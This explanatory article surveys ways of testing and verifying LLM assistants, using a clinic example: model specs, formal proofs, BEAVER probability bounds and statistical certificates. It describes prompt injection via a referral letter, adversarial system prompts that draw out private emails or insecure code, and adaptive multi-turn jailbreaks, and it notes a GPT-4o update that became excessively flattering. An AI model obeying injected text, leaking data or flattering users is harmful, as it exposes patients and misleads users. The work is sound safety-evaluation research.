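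The fall occurred because ChatGPT-5 sometimes rejected "more" when the pupil typed it in lower case, which Jin scored as a violation. The most detailed prompt gave the valid commands as "MORE" and "CHANGE" and told the tutor to reject anything else. The model had arguably followed this instruction literally, so the specification was at least partly at fault. The experiment covers only one simple protocol, scored by hand, but a clinic could easily make the same mistake with a list of symptoms.

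OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a plain-language description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Spec as a mixture of hard rules, defaults that users or developers can change, guidance for grey areas and sample answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI argued that specific guidance reduces variation across similar prompts, and it intended the Spec to be a list of behaviours to evaluate. Using a test suite built from that list, it measured overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

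In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published by OpenAI, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The update also dropped most of the style rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the remaining rules are defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

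Values are harder to test because they can conflict. Suppose a man describes a heart attack to the clinic's assistant and adds that he doesn't want an ambulance. Respect for his agency might favour accepting his decision, while harm minimisation favours pressing him to reconsider. Until someone decides which reply is right, a tester has no oracle. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) raised this objection to the constitution Anthropic had published for its Claude models, because that document left the model to balance competing principles. OpenAI (2025) had recognised the problem too in the April 2025 version of the Spec, calling its own overarching goals "too broad to dictate specific actions" in complex cases where they might conflict.

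The October update to OpenAI's Model Spec may have changed less than its new structure suggests. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the "red line" principles unchanged and the order of authority among instructions essentially the same. Existing tests of those principles should therefore still apply. Some of the deleted passages, such as the instruction to love humanity, would have been hard to test anyway.

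Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers. This matters for testing because a worked example can also serve as a test case that includes its own oracle. An example that almost any sensible reply would satisfy shows little about how a model should handle a hard case.

Values cover situations that a list of rules leaves out, such as the call about a grey, sweating father, which mentioned none of the clinic's listed symptoms. Judging whether a reply serves the caller's needs is closer to validation than to verification, and requires a person who understands those needs. The clinic can keep firm, testable rules for the emergencies it has thought of and have clinicians review realistic conversations for the rest.

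A published specification is evidence only of what a developer intends. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model excessively flattering, although OpenAI's specification discouraged this. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (quoted by Constantin). GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes between evidence from a model's behaviour and evidence about the developer's processes, and lists how to evaluate adherence as an open question.

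### What developers test in practice

Most developers of LLM-based systems write tests, but few of the tests are designed to make the model misbehave. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the code and documents in the repositories of 157 open-source agents, which are systems that let a model act through tools such as a browser or a command line.

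| Kind of test found | Projects out of 157 |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (61%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (50%) |
| Prompt injection or other adversarial prompts | 8 (5%) |

The conventional tests check, for example, whether the code reads a tool's arguments correctly. Security tests check boundaries, such as whether a browser agent can open a forbidden site. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. At the clinic, a tester might hide a line in a referral letter telling the assistant to look up another patient. Dai and colleagues found no such tests in 97.8% of the projects where they considered them most relevant.

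These figures describe what developers made public by May 2026. Some developers may run further tests privately, and a test file in a repository may not work well. The sample contains many coding and browser agents, and the researchers did not measure how consistently reviewers classified the projects.

Dai and colleagues recommend that every route to a powerful action have a test that fails when its safeguard is removed. For R1, a developer could delete the patient filter from a copy of the clinic's query code and run the tests again. If every test still passes, none of them was testing R1.

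## Mathematical proofs about the model

A test suite covers only the messages in it, whereas a mathematical proof can also cover messages that nobody has tried. Researchers prove either that a neural network's output has some property for every input in a set, or that its answer to one particular prompt is acceptable with at least a certain probability. Proofs over sets of inputs have so far worked only on language models much smaller than a clinic would use. Proofs about one prompt already work on models with 70 billion parameters, though only for short answers.

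### Proof over a set of inputs

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the statement to prove as

for every *x* in *X*, ψ(*f*(*x*)) holds,

where *f* is the network, *X* is a set of inputs and ψ is the required property. In the most widely studied case, *X* contains one picture and every picture that differs from it only slightly, and ψ requires the network to give them all the same label. Researchers call this local robustness. (Robustness is also the subject of the standard ISO/IEC 24029-2.)

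Verification programs usually search for a counterexample. They write the network's arithmetic and the limits of the input set as equations and inequalities, add the negation of the property, and pass them all to a solver. Any solution is an input that violates the property. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the property holds for the whole set.

Suppose a toy network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, the severity of a patient's pain, *a*, and breathlessness, *b*. It computes an emergency score *E* and a routine score *R*:

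*E* = max(0, 2*a* + *b* − 0.5)

*R* = max(0, 2*a* − *b* − 0.5)

Each line is one neuron, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero, a step called ReLU. The clinic wants to prove that *E* exceeds *R* whenever *a* is between 0.6 and 0.8 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3. The solver receives those ranges, the two equations and the negated property, *E* ≤ *R*. Within the ranges both neurons give positive results, so *E* − *R* = 2*b*, which is at least 0.2. The solver's constraints therefore have no solution, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many possible patients within the ranges.

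This gets slow with more neurons, because each ReLU can be on (passing a value through) or off (giving zero), and the solver may have to consider every combination. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case.

Interval propagation is much cheaper. It works out the lowest and highest value of each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. *R* is lowest when pain is 0.6 and breathlessness is 0.3, which gives 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4. It is highest at 0.8 and 0.1, which gives 1.6 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.0. In the same way, *E* lies between 0.8 and 1.4. For a whole layer with weights *W* and constants *c*, inputs between *l* and *u* give results between

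*W*⁺*l* + *W*⁻*u* + *c* and *W*⁺*u* + *W*⁻*l* + *c*,

where *W*⁺ contains the positive weights and *W*⁻ the negative ones. ReLU then raises any negative limit to zero.

The toy example also shows how this method loses precision. The two ranges allow *E* − *R* to be anywhere from 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 to 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0, but the true range is 0.2 to 0.6. A value of −0.2 would require the patient's pain to be 0.6 in one neuron and 0.8 in the other. Researchers call the calculated range an over-approximation because it contains every real result but also some impossible ones. Interval propagation is therefore sound but incomplete, and here it would return "unknown" for a property that is true.

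A program can recover the lost precision by splitting the set. If it cuts the range of *a* into four equal parts, interval propagation gives a difference of at least 0.1 in each part, which completes the proof. But cutting each of 100 inputs into four would produce 4¹⁰⁰ parts. Another method, CROWN, expresses the limits on each neuron's value as formulas in the original inputs, so the two 2*a* terms cancel. A tool that combines CROWN with splitting won the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, every year from 2021 to 2024. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

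Imprecision also accumulates from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced CROWN with interval propagation in some inner layers of networks that recognise handwritten digits. The final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers and by almost 800 in one with six.

### Attention and size

Large language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than the networks above. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. Its attention layers update each token using a weighted average of information from other tokens. To find the weights, they multiply numbers computed from pairs of tokens and pass the resulting scores through softmax, the exponential formula that also turns scores into token probabilities.

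Multiplication inside the model is one difficulty for these proofs. If two numbers *q* and *k* both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most *q* and at most *k*, but a fast verification program has to use a single simple upper limit. At *q* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.1, the product is 0.09, so the limit *k* is nearly exact, while the limit *q* is ten times the product. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, search for the best mixture of the two limits, whereas the previous leading method always used the same one. They tested ten models with up to six layers that classify reviews as positive or negative. For each review, they measured how far one word's embedding could move while the method could still prove that the classification stayed the same. In the six-layer models, this distance was up to 3.6 times as large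 as with the older method.

Softmax is another difficulty, because each weight depends on every score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest limit possible given only a separate range for each score. In artificial test cases with a fixed amount of disturbance, the method proved the property in 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. It did better on some small image models. One of them distinguishes a handwritten 0 from a 1 by splitting the picture into 49 patches, each treated as a token. The method certified 92.5% of the pictures that this model classified correctly. The clinic's prompt, by comparison, has thousands of tokens. A tighter limit would need information that separate ranges discard, such as which scores rise and fall together.

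Larger models also take more computing resources to verify. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's experiments, a single wide layer had about 4 gigabytes of weights, but verifying a batch of inputs took nearly 27 gigabytes of memory.

### The largest transformers verified so far

The largest language model verified from end to end appears to be GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) verified that its most likely next token stays the same when all the numbers in the prompt's embeddings shift slightly.

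The method uses the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4, respectively. The first must be larger than the second, even though both ranges include 0.5, because two weights of 0.5 would leave nothing for the third, which is at least 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues certified for 45 of 50 prompts that the top token would stay ahead of the 19 closest alternatives. When they included the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they could certify only 20 prompts. These results are not strict proofs, because the researchers estimated one error term by sampling and doubled it for safety. A search for counterexamples found none in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is good evidence that the margin was large enough.

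They also applied the method to GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, but only to show that one attention layer would keep giving the most weight to the same token. This succeeded in 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per prompt. *BlockCert* (2025) certified limits for selected parts of models as large as TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. For whole networks, it relied on assumptions and on errors measured with a set of test prompts, and it disclaimed any guarantee for all inputs.

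### Which sentences does the set contain?

Zhang and colleagues allowed each number in an embedding to shift by 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The certified set therefore contains infinitely many embeddings, but only one sentence that a person could type. A clinic wants the same advice for "my chest hurts" and "I've got chest pain", but these sentences are too far apart for such a small set to include both. A set large enough to include both would also include sentences with other meanings.

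Zhang and colleagues also tried a set containing five paraphrases of equal length and all the numerical mixtures of them. This set extended up to 3,500 times as far as the small shifts, and with it they found differences in stability between two parts of a very small model that had looked identical before. This is a step towards proofs about meaning, but people still have to write the paraphrases, and a sixth paraphrase may fall outside the set.

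Another approach is to list the permitted changes word by word. If each word in a ten-word message has four permitted synonyms, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, versions of the message. For each word, a program can find the lowest and highest value of each number across the five embeddings, then propagate these intervals through the network. One successful calculation covers every version. The result is less precise because the intervals also include many points that don't correspond to any word. The list also doesn't cover a caller who puts the words in a different order.

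Random deletion can guarantee that a classifier's answer will not change when a few words are replaced, and it requires no analysis of the network's interior. Suppose a filter classifies a 20-word message by majority vote over many copies, each with all but two randomly chosen words hidden. If someone replaces one word, only the 10% of copies that show that word can be classified differently. Replacing two words affects 19.5% of copies, and replacing three affects 28.4%. If 75% of the copies were originally classified as "emergency", at least 55.5% will still be after any two replacements, so the filter's answer will stay the same, but three replacements could change it.

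The 75% is an estimate from sampled copies, so the guarantee is statistical. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also describes existing certificates for language models against changes to the prompt's tokens as statistical. The guarantee also covers changes that should alter the answer. Replacing two words can turn "crushing chest pain" into "mild toe pain", and a filter that still gives "emergency" counts as robust even though it is wrong. The method is better suited to an attacker's meaningless insertions or misspellings than to ordinary changes of wording.

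### Proofs for every possible prompt

A clinic might prefer a proof that covers all prompts up to some length. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, explain why this is infeasible for a method that uses only inputs and outputs. In the worst case, a sound method of this kind has to test every prompt, because any prompt it skips might fail, and the number of prompts grows exponentially with length. They conclude that practical verification needs a set of inputs with a compact description. Their own construction uses the network's internals, but it handles only single-layer transformers.

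Developers could instead try to build a model whose output cannot change abruptly. A network has a Lipschitz bound of *L* if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than *L* times that distance. With a small *L*, a proof for one input also covers nearby inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), a model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, while an ordinary model reached 39.4%. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to prove anything useful.

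Even if these methods scaled, two other obstacles would remain. The verification programs need the model's parameters, which the suppliers of most commercial models keep secret. They also assume that an input always produces the same output, and Wadhwa and colleagues note that existing verifiers cannot handle text drawn at random, token by token.

Suppose that, instead of free text, the clinic considered only messages of the form "I have had [symptom] for [number] hours", with 30 symptoms and 48 numbers. That makes 1,440 prompts, few enough to test them all. But each prompt has an enormous number of possible answers, and a test covers only the answers the model happens to generate.

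### How BEAVER bounds the answers to one prompt

BEAVER, the method developed by Wadhwa and colleagues, takes one prompt and calculates limits on the probability that the model's answer satisfies an oracle. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

μ(*t*₁*t*₂…*t*ₙ) = *P*(*t*₁ | prompt) × *P*(*t*₂ | prompt, *t*₁) × … × *P*(*t*ₙ | prompt, *t*₁…*t*ₙ₋₁).

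The quantity of interest, *P*, is the sum of μ over all answers the oracle accepts. Nobody can list them all, but a program can add up the probabilities of the most likely ones and track how much probability is left.

BEAVER stores the answers in a tree. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds one token. The ends of the branches form the frontier, where each entry is confirmed as good, confirmed as bad or unresolved. At each step, BEAVER picks the unresolved entry with the highest probability. If the entry is a complete answer, the oracle judges it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens and adds a branch for each. BEAVER stops when every unresolved entry has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance, or when the computing budget runs out.

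Suppose a man has told the clinic's assistant that he has crushing chest pain and wants an appointment. The table shows BEAVER's steps on this invented example, with a tolerance of 0.04. To keep the table short, each phrase counts as one token and a full stop ends the answer.

| Step (invented example) | Good | Bad | Unresolved | Limits on *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the empty answer: "Call" 0.50, "Go" 0.20, "Come" 0.08, many others 0.22 in total | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 to 1.00 |
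| Expand "Call": "Call an ambulance." 0.44, others 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 to 1.00 |
| Judge "Call an ambulance.": good | 0.44 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 to 1.00 |
| Expand "Go": "Go to the emergency department now." 0.18, others 0.02 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 to 1.00 |
| Judge "Go to the emergency department now.": good | 0.62 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| Expand "Come": "Come on Tuesday." 0.05, others 0.03 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
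| Judge "Come on Tuesday.": bad | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.62 to 0.95 |

None of the remaining entries is above 0.04, so BEAVER stops. *P* is at least 0.62, if all the unresolved answers are bad, and at most 0.62 + 0.33 = 0.95, if they are all good. A clinic that requires 99% of answers to be acceptable therefore has proof that the assistant fails on this prompt, although a third of the probability is still unresolved. If the clinic required 90%, these bounds would not show whether the assistant passes.

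The limits are sound at every step. When BEAVER expands an entry, the probabilities of the new branches add up to the probability of the old one, so the probabilities of the good, bad and unresolved entries always total 1. Every possible answer either is a judged entry or falls under exactly one unresolved entry.

Taking the most likely entry first is also the most efficient order. An answer's probability never rises as the answer gets longer. To reach a given tolerance, any method that builds the tree this way must expand every beginning whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

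It is much easier to prove that a prompt fails a requirement than that it meets one. To show that a prompt misses a 99% requirement, BEAVER has to find bad answers with a total probability of just over 1%. If the clinic wants assurance, it needs proof that the prompt meets the requirement, and for that BEAVER has to find good answers with a total probability of 99%.

### Tests on five open models

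Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five models whose parameters are public, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 300 prompts for each of three tasks:

- **Privacy:** the prompt lists five people with their email addresses and asks for a sixth person's address. An answer is bad if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the emails of the company Enron.
- **Code:** the model continues a program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure, and a rule-based detector checks the result.
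- **Toxicity:** the model continues the beginning of a sentence, and a small trained classifier checks for toxic language.

The researchers called a prompt risky if they could prove that *P* was below 0.9, and safe if they could prove it was at least 0.9. Each prompt included a system prompt designed to make the model misbehave, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would see a failure.

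| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

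The privacy task is relevant to R1, the clinic's rule against disclosing another patient's record, because a filter on database queries cannot stop a model from repeating personal data that it memorised in training. BEAVER left 6% of the cases unresolved for short strings such as addresses, and 46% for code.

The researchers compared BEAVER with a method that draws complete answers at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the different answers it has seen. With BEAVER, 7.6 times as many prompts were certified as risky for toxicity, and 1.2 times as many for code. For privacy the two methods were about equal, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs of the model. Sampling wastes runs on repeated answers. In the chest-pain example, 44% of draws would give "Call an ambulance.", and only the first would add to the total.

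The figure of 7.6 overstates the advantage over ordinary testing, because the sampling method also had to give certain results. On the toxicity prompts, Gemma-3-12B gave a toxic continuation with an average probability of at least 68%. A tester who drew 20 answers and found 10 of them toxic could reject a failure rate of 10% or less, since a rate that low would produce 10 or more toxic answers in fewer than 1 in 100,000 such samples. BEAVER's exact limits are more useful when failures are rare or when someone needs a result that doesn't depend on random sampling.

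In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues also search for bad answers and add up their probabilities, but they calculate no lower limit on *P*, so their method cannot show that a prompt is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the method to compare it with BEAVER. Out of 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, their version certified 20 as risky and BEAVER certified 47.

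### The cost of longer answers

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on code and toxicity, and it could finish all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes on one or two graphics processors. It handles vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens by following no more than the 500 most likely tokens at each step and counting the rest as unresolved, which keeps the limits sound.

Greater precision requires more computation. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of open prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of model runs per prompt from 219 to 6,126.

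The main restriction is answer length. Wadhwa and colleagues cut answers off at 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. If every token in an answer has a probability of 90%, a 32-token answer has a probability of 3.4% and a 100-token answer 0.003%. With the 0.1% tolerance they used for code and toxicity, BEAVER would never reach the end of the 100-token answer.

Long, polite answers are particularly hard to certify. In an additional experiment, a reasoning model, which writes out its thoughts before it answers, decided to refuse in 301 of 500 toxicity cases. BEAVER could certify the answer as safe in only one of those 301 cases, because the probability was spread over too many phrasings of the refusal.

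The clinic could avoid some of this by requiring the emergency instruction in the first sentence and judging only that sentence. That sentence would be short enough for BEAVER, but the proof would not rule out a second sentence that withdraws the instruction.

Reasoning models add another gap, because their reasoning is far too long to explore in full. Wadhwa and colleagues instead drew 50 samples of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and bounded only the answer that followed each sample. For one of the two models they tested, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some samples and safe after others. A proof about the answer after one sample is therefore weak evidence about the prompt as a whole.

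### LLMChecker and truncated text generation

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) also explores a tree of possible answers, but leaves out the less likely tokens. At each step, the tool LLMChecker keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches *k*. It assigns the remaining probability to an end state that represents every other token. The result is a Markov chain, a network of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. A standard program called a model checker then calculates the exact probability of an event in this chain.

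LLMChecker's queries use PCTL, a formal language that can express conditions over time, such as "a word for a man eventually appears" or "the text stays readable at every step". BEAVER checks complete answers, so LLMChecker is more convenient for a property that must hold at every step.

One test used the prompt "The player won because" with several models and followed the next five tokens, with α = 0.8 and *k* = 15. For Mistral-7B, the probability that a male term appeared was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for a female term. The chain for the male terms had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours.

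These figures are exact for the truncated process but not for the model. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps may keep as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%. The true probability of a male term within five tokens is therefore at least 3.65%, but it could be much higher. In the chest-pain example, a truncated calculation might report 5% bad answers and leave out the 33% that BEAVER counts as unresolved. For the same reason, a reported probability of zero doesn't show that the model will never produce the forbidden text. Truncation had a small effect when Gross and colleagues followed Gemma-2B for two tokens. The calculated probability of a male term was 0.5% when they kept up to 32,000 tokens per step and 0.4% when they kept nine.

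They also replaced "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" and "jock". The probability of a male term changed considerably and was highest for "athlete" and "champ". Each figure was exact but applied only to its own wording.

### Conditions for a proof about one prompt

Both methods need the model's probabilities for the next token. A clinic that runs an open model can read them directly, but one that rents a model may receive only the text, or the probabilities of the top few tokens. It would then have to rely on the supplier for verification.

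The proof must also use the same probabilities as the assistant. Wadhwa and colleagues verified their models at a temperature of 1, so their results do not apply to a clinic that uses 0.5, where every entry in the tree would have a different probability. Even at a fixed temperature, rounding on the server can shift the probabilities slightly. The researchers noticed this variation when they repeated a run with a larger computing budget, but the variation and the larger budget together changed the count in each category by at most two prompts out of 300.

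BEAVER's oracle can be a string search, a trained classifier or a judge model with its randomness switched off, but it must always give the same verdict on the same answer. If the clinic's judge wrongly accepts "get seen today" for a heart attack, BEAVER will add the probability of that answer to the good total, and the limits will be mathematically correct for a requirement the clinic never intended.

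Finally, the proof holds for one exact prompt. If the man with chest pain leaves out a comma, or the clinic updates its opening hours, the calculation has to be repeated. Wadhwa and colleagues also drew prompts at random and verified each one, which gives a statistical certificate for the distribution of prompts.

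## Statistical guarantees over many prompts

A clinic can draw messages at random from a prompt distribution, which is a stated rule for generating prompts, and use the results to bound the system's failure rate over the whole distribution. This bound, called a statistical certificate, is useful because the clinic cannot verify the system's response to every message patients might send. It requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so the clinic can also obtain one for a rented model.

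### From a sample to a bound

Suppose the assistant mishandles a share *p* of the emergency messages in the distribution. If the clinic draws *n* messages independently and runs each one once, the probability of exactly *k* failures is

C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* runs fail.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is the standard choice for such certificates. It contains the failure rates that are compatible with the observed number of failures, *k*. At 95% confidence, its upper limit is the failure rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer failures is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the probability of *k* or more failures is 2.5%. For example, three failures in 300 runs give an interval from 0.2% to 2.9%.

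If there are no failures, only the upper limit matters, and the clinic can use the whole 5% on that side. The probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A single failure in those 300 runs would raise the limit to 1.6%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure.

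Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 messages a day and 20 of them describe an emergency. R1, on patient records, applies to all 1,000, and R2, on emergencies, applies to the 20.

| Clean runs | Limit on the failure rate | R1: disclosures, at most | R2: missed emergencies, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day | 1 every 5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day | 1 every 50 days |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 every 1,000 days | 1 every 137 years |

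Patients would take about 410 years to send 3 million emergency messages, so the clinic would have to generate nearly all of its test messages. It would also need a judge for the replies. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the limits on the true failure rate double.

The 95% describes how often the method works. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 runs without a failure. If the clinic responds to each failed test by making a system prompt change that doesn't affect the failure rate and testing again with new messages, the chance of passing within 20 tests rises to 63%. A certificate therefore means little unless the clinic also reports the failed attempts.

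### Why 1,000 runs may be worth only 95

If the clinic draws 50 prompts and runs each one 20 times, the 1,000 results are not independent, because a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again.

The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the results for one prompt resemble each other. At ρ = 1, a prompt either always passes or always fails, so the 19 extra runs add nothing. At ρ = 0, the prompt makes no difference to the failure rate. With *m* runs per prompt, the correlation multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The effective number of independent runs is therefore

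*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) = 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 95

when *N* is 1,000 and ρ is 0.5. Increasing the number of runs per prompt from 20 to 1,000 would raise it only to about 100. If the clinic wants the overall failure rate, it should use 1,000 different prompts once each. Repeated runs are useful for a different purpose, which is finding out how reliably the assistant handles a particular message.

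If none of the 1,000 runs fails, the clinic can't estimate ρ, because there are no failures to correlate. The cautious choice is to count each of the 50 prompts as a single trial, which gives an upper limit of 5.8% on the failure rate, instead of the 0.3% from counting every run.

Rewordings of the same cases cause the same problem, and repeated experiments can too. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies conformal methods, which use a calibration sample to decide when a model should withhold its answer. In one set of tests, 1 of 261 certified configurations broke its guarantee, which puts an upper limit of 2.1% on the rate of broken guarantees if the 261 are independent. But they came from running the same 716 configurations with five random seeds, so many were probably repeats, and the limit should be higher.

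### Writing the distribution as a program

A certificate is only as clear as the distribution it covers. A description such as "typical emergency messages" is too vague to sample from or dispute. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for stating a distribution exactly. A Lumos program starts from a graph, a set of items (nodes) with links (edges) between related ones.

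For R2, the nodes might be symptoms and people, with an edge between symptoms that often occur together, such as chest pain and sweating. The program would then generate and test one message as follows:

1. Draw a symptom, using weights that the clinic has chosen.
2. Draw a second symptom from those linked to the first.
3. Draw the person who is ill, such as "my father".
4. Put the three into a template, such as "[Person] has [symptom] and [symptom]. Do you have anything on Thursday?"
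5. Send the message to the assistant, pass the reply to a judge and record a pass or a failure.

A command at the top of the program sets the confidence level, the type of interval and the number of samples. Lumos repeats the steps once for each sample and then calculates the certificate. A doctor who thinks the program generates too few strokes can point to the weight and ask for it to be changed.

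The graph can also supply the correct answer. Chaudhary and colleagues describe a test based on PrimeKG, a medical database with about 17,000 diseases. A program draws a drug, a disease the drug treats and a disease for which it is dangerous, then generates a question asking which drug treats the first disease but is dangerous for patients with the second. The correct answer is the drug the program drew.

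Lumos starts every repetition from the same state with fresh random numbers, so the draws are independent and follow the same distribution. The external tools must also carry nothing over from one run to the next, so a judge model needs a new session each time. Nor can the tools change during the test. If the supplier updates the assistant's model after 500 of 1,000 runs, the certificate describes a mixture of two systems.

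The choice of distribution can change the result greatly. Chaudhary and colleagues tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on simulated driving scenes. In one test, they asked whether a right turn was possible when the road was always clear. With 200 samples per condition, Qwen2-VL's certified accuracy was 78–88% at noon in clear weather and 3–10% in heavy rain. A certificate for a mixture of weather conditions would not have shown this difference. The effect of rain also depended on the question. When asked whether it needed to stop for a barrier, the same model scored 79–90% in rain and 49–61% in clear weather.

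### Certificates for leaks of private data

Chaudhary and colleagues also combined Lumos with BEAVER, which calculates bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt is acceptable. They took ten requests for email addresses from the Enron data and preceded each with randomly assembled instructions designed to make the model reveal private information. For each request, they drew 50 such prompts, ran BEAVER on each and bounded the average probability of an acceptable answer.

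Averaged over the ten requests, the probability of revealing private email information was between 24% and 48% for Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters, and between 10% and 61% for Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters. But when the researchers drew a single answer per prompt, the interval for both models was 1–6%.

According to Chaudhary and colleagues, this gap arises because the single answers reflect only the models' default decoding settings, whereas BEAVER covers all possible answers. If both methods measured the same process, they should agree, because the average leak probability over a set of prompts is the chance that one random answer to one random prompt contains a leak. The 1–6% is therefore more relevant to someone who runs the model with the default settings, and the 24% to a developer who plans to publish the model's parameters, because other people can then choose their own settings.

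Wadhwa and colleagues certified the share of prompts that BEAVER can prove risky, meaning that more than 10% of the answers are bad. For each task, they used 300 prompts, each a random pairing of a base request with an adversarial system prompt.

| Task | Share of prompts that are risky, at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 42% for each of the five models |
| Insecure code | 27% for each model, 46% for Llama-3.3-70B |
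| Toxicity | 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 83–90% for the other three |

The paper's introduction gives the 42% as a minimum for every model on all three tasks, but the detailed results support it only for privacy. On the privacy task, the five intervals overlap, so the test can't show that any model leaks less than the others.

A risky prompt may not fail every time. If 42% of prompts each produce a leak more than 10% of the time, the certified lower bound on the leak rate for a random prompt is about 4%, but the true rate could be much higher.

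The certificate also covers only the requests and system prompts in the collection. The privacy task had 50 base requests, each paired with 100–200 system prompts. The 300 draws are independent samples of those pairs, but they contain at most 50 different requests. Generalizing to requests outside the collection raises the problem of repeated prompts again.

### Certificates for whole conversations

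A conversation can fail at any turn, and earlier turns affect later ones. Testers can still use the same statistics if they count each conversation as one trial.

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this for conversations in which a user tries to extract dangerous information. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they generated 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. Each conversation was a sequence of these questions, and it counted as a failure if GPT-4o judged that any reply revealed the target information.

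They defined several ways to draw the questions. One picked them at random and sometimes added a jailbreak, text designed to overcome a model's safety training. Another followed a path through linked questions. An adaptive version chose questions closer to the harmful goal when the model answered and further from it when the model refused. The adaptive questions depend on the model's replies, but separate conversations remain independent because each follows the same fixed procedure.

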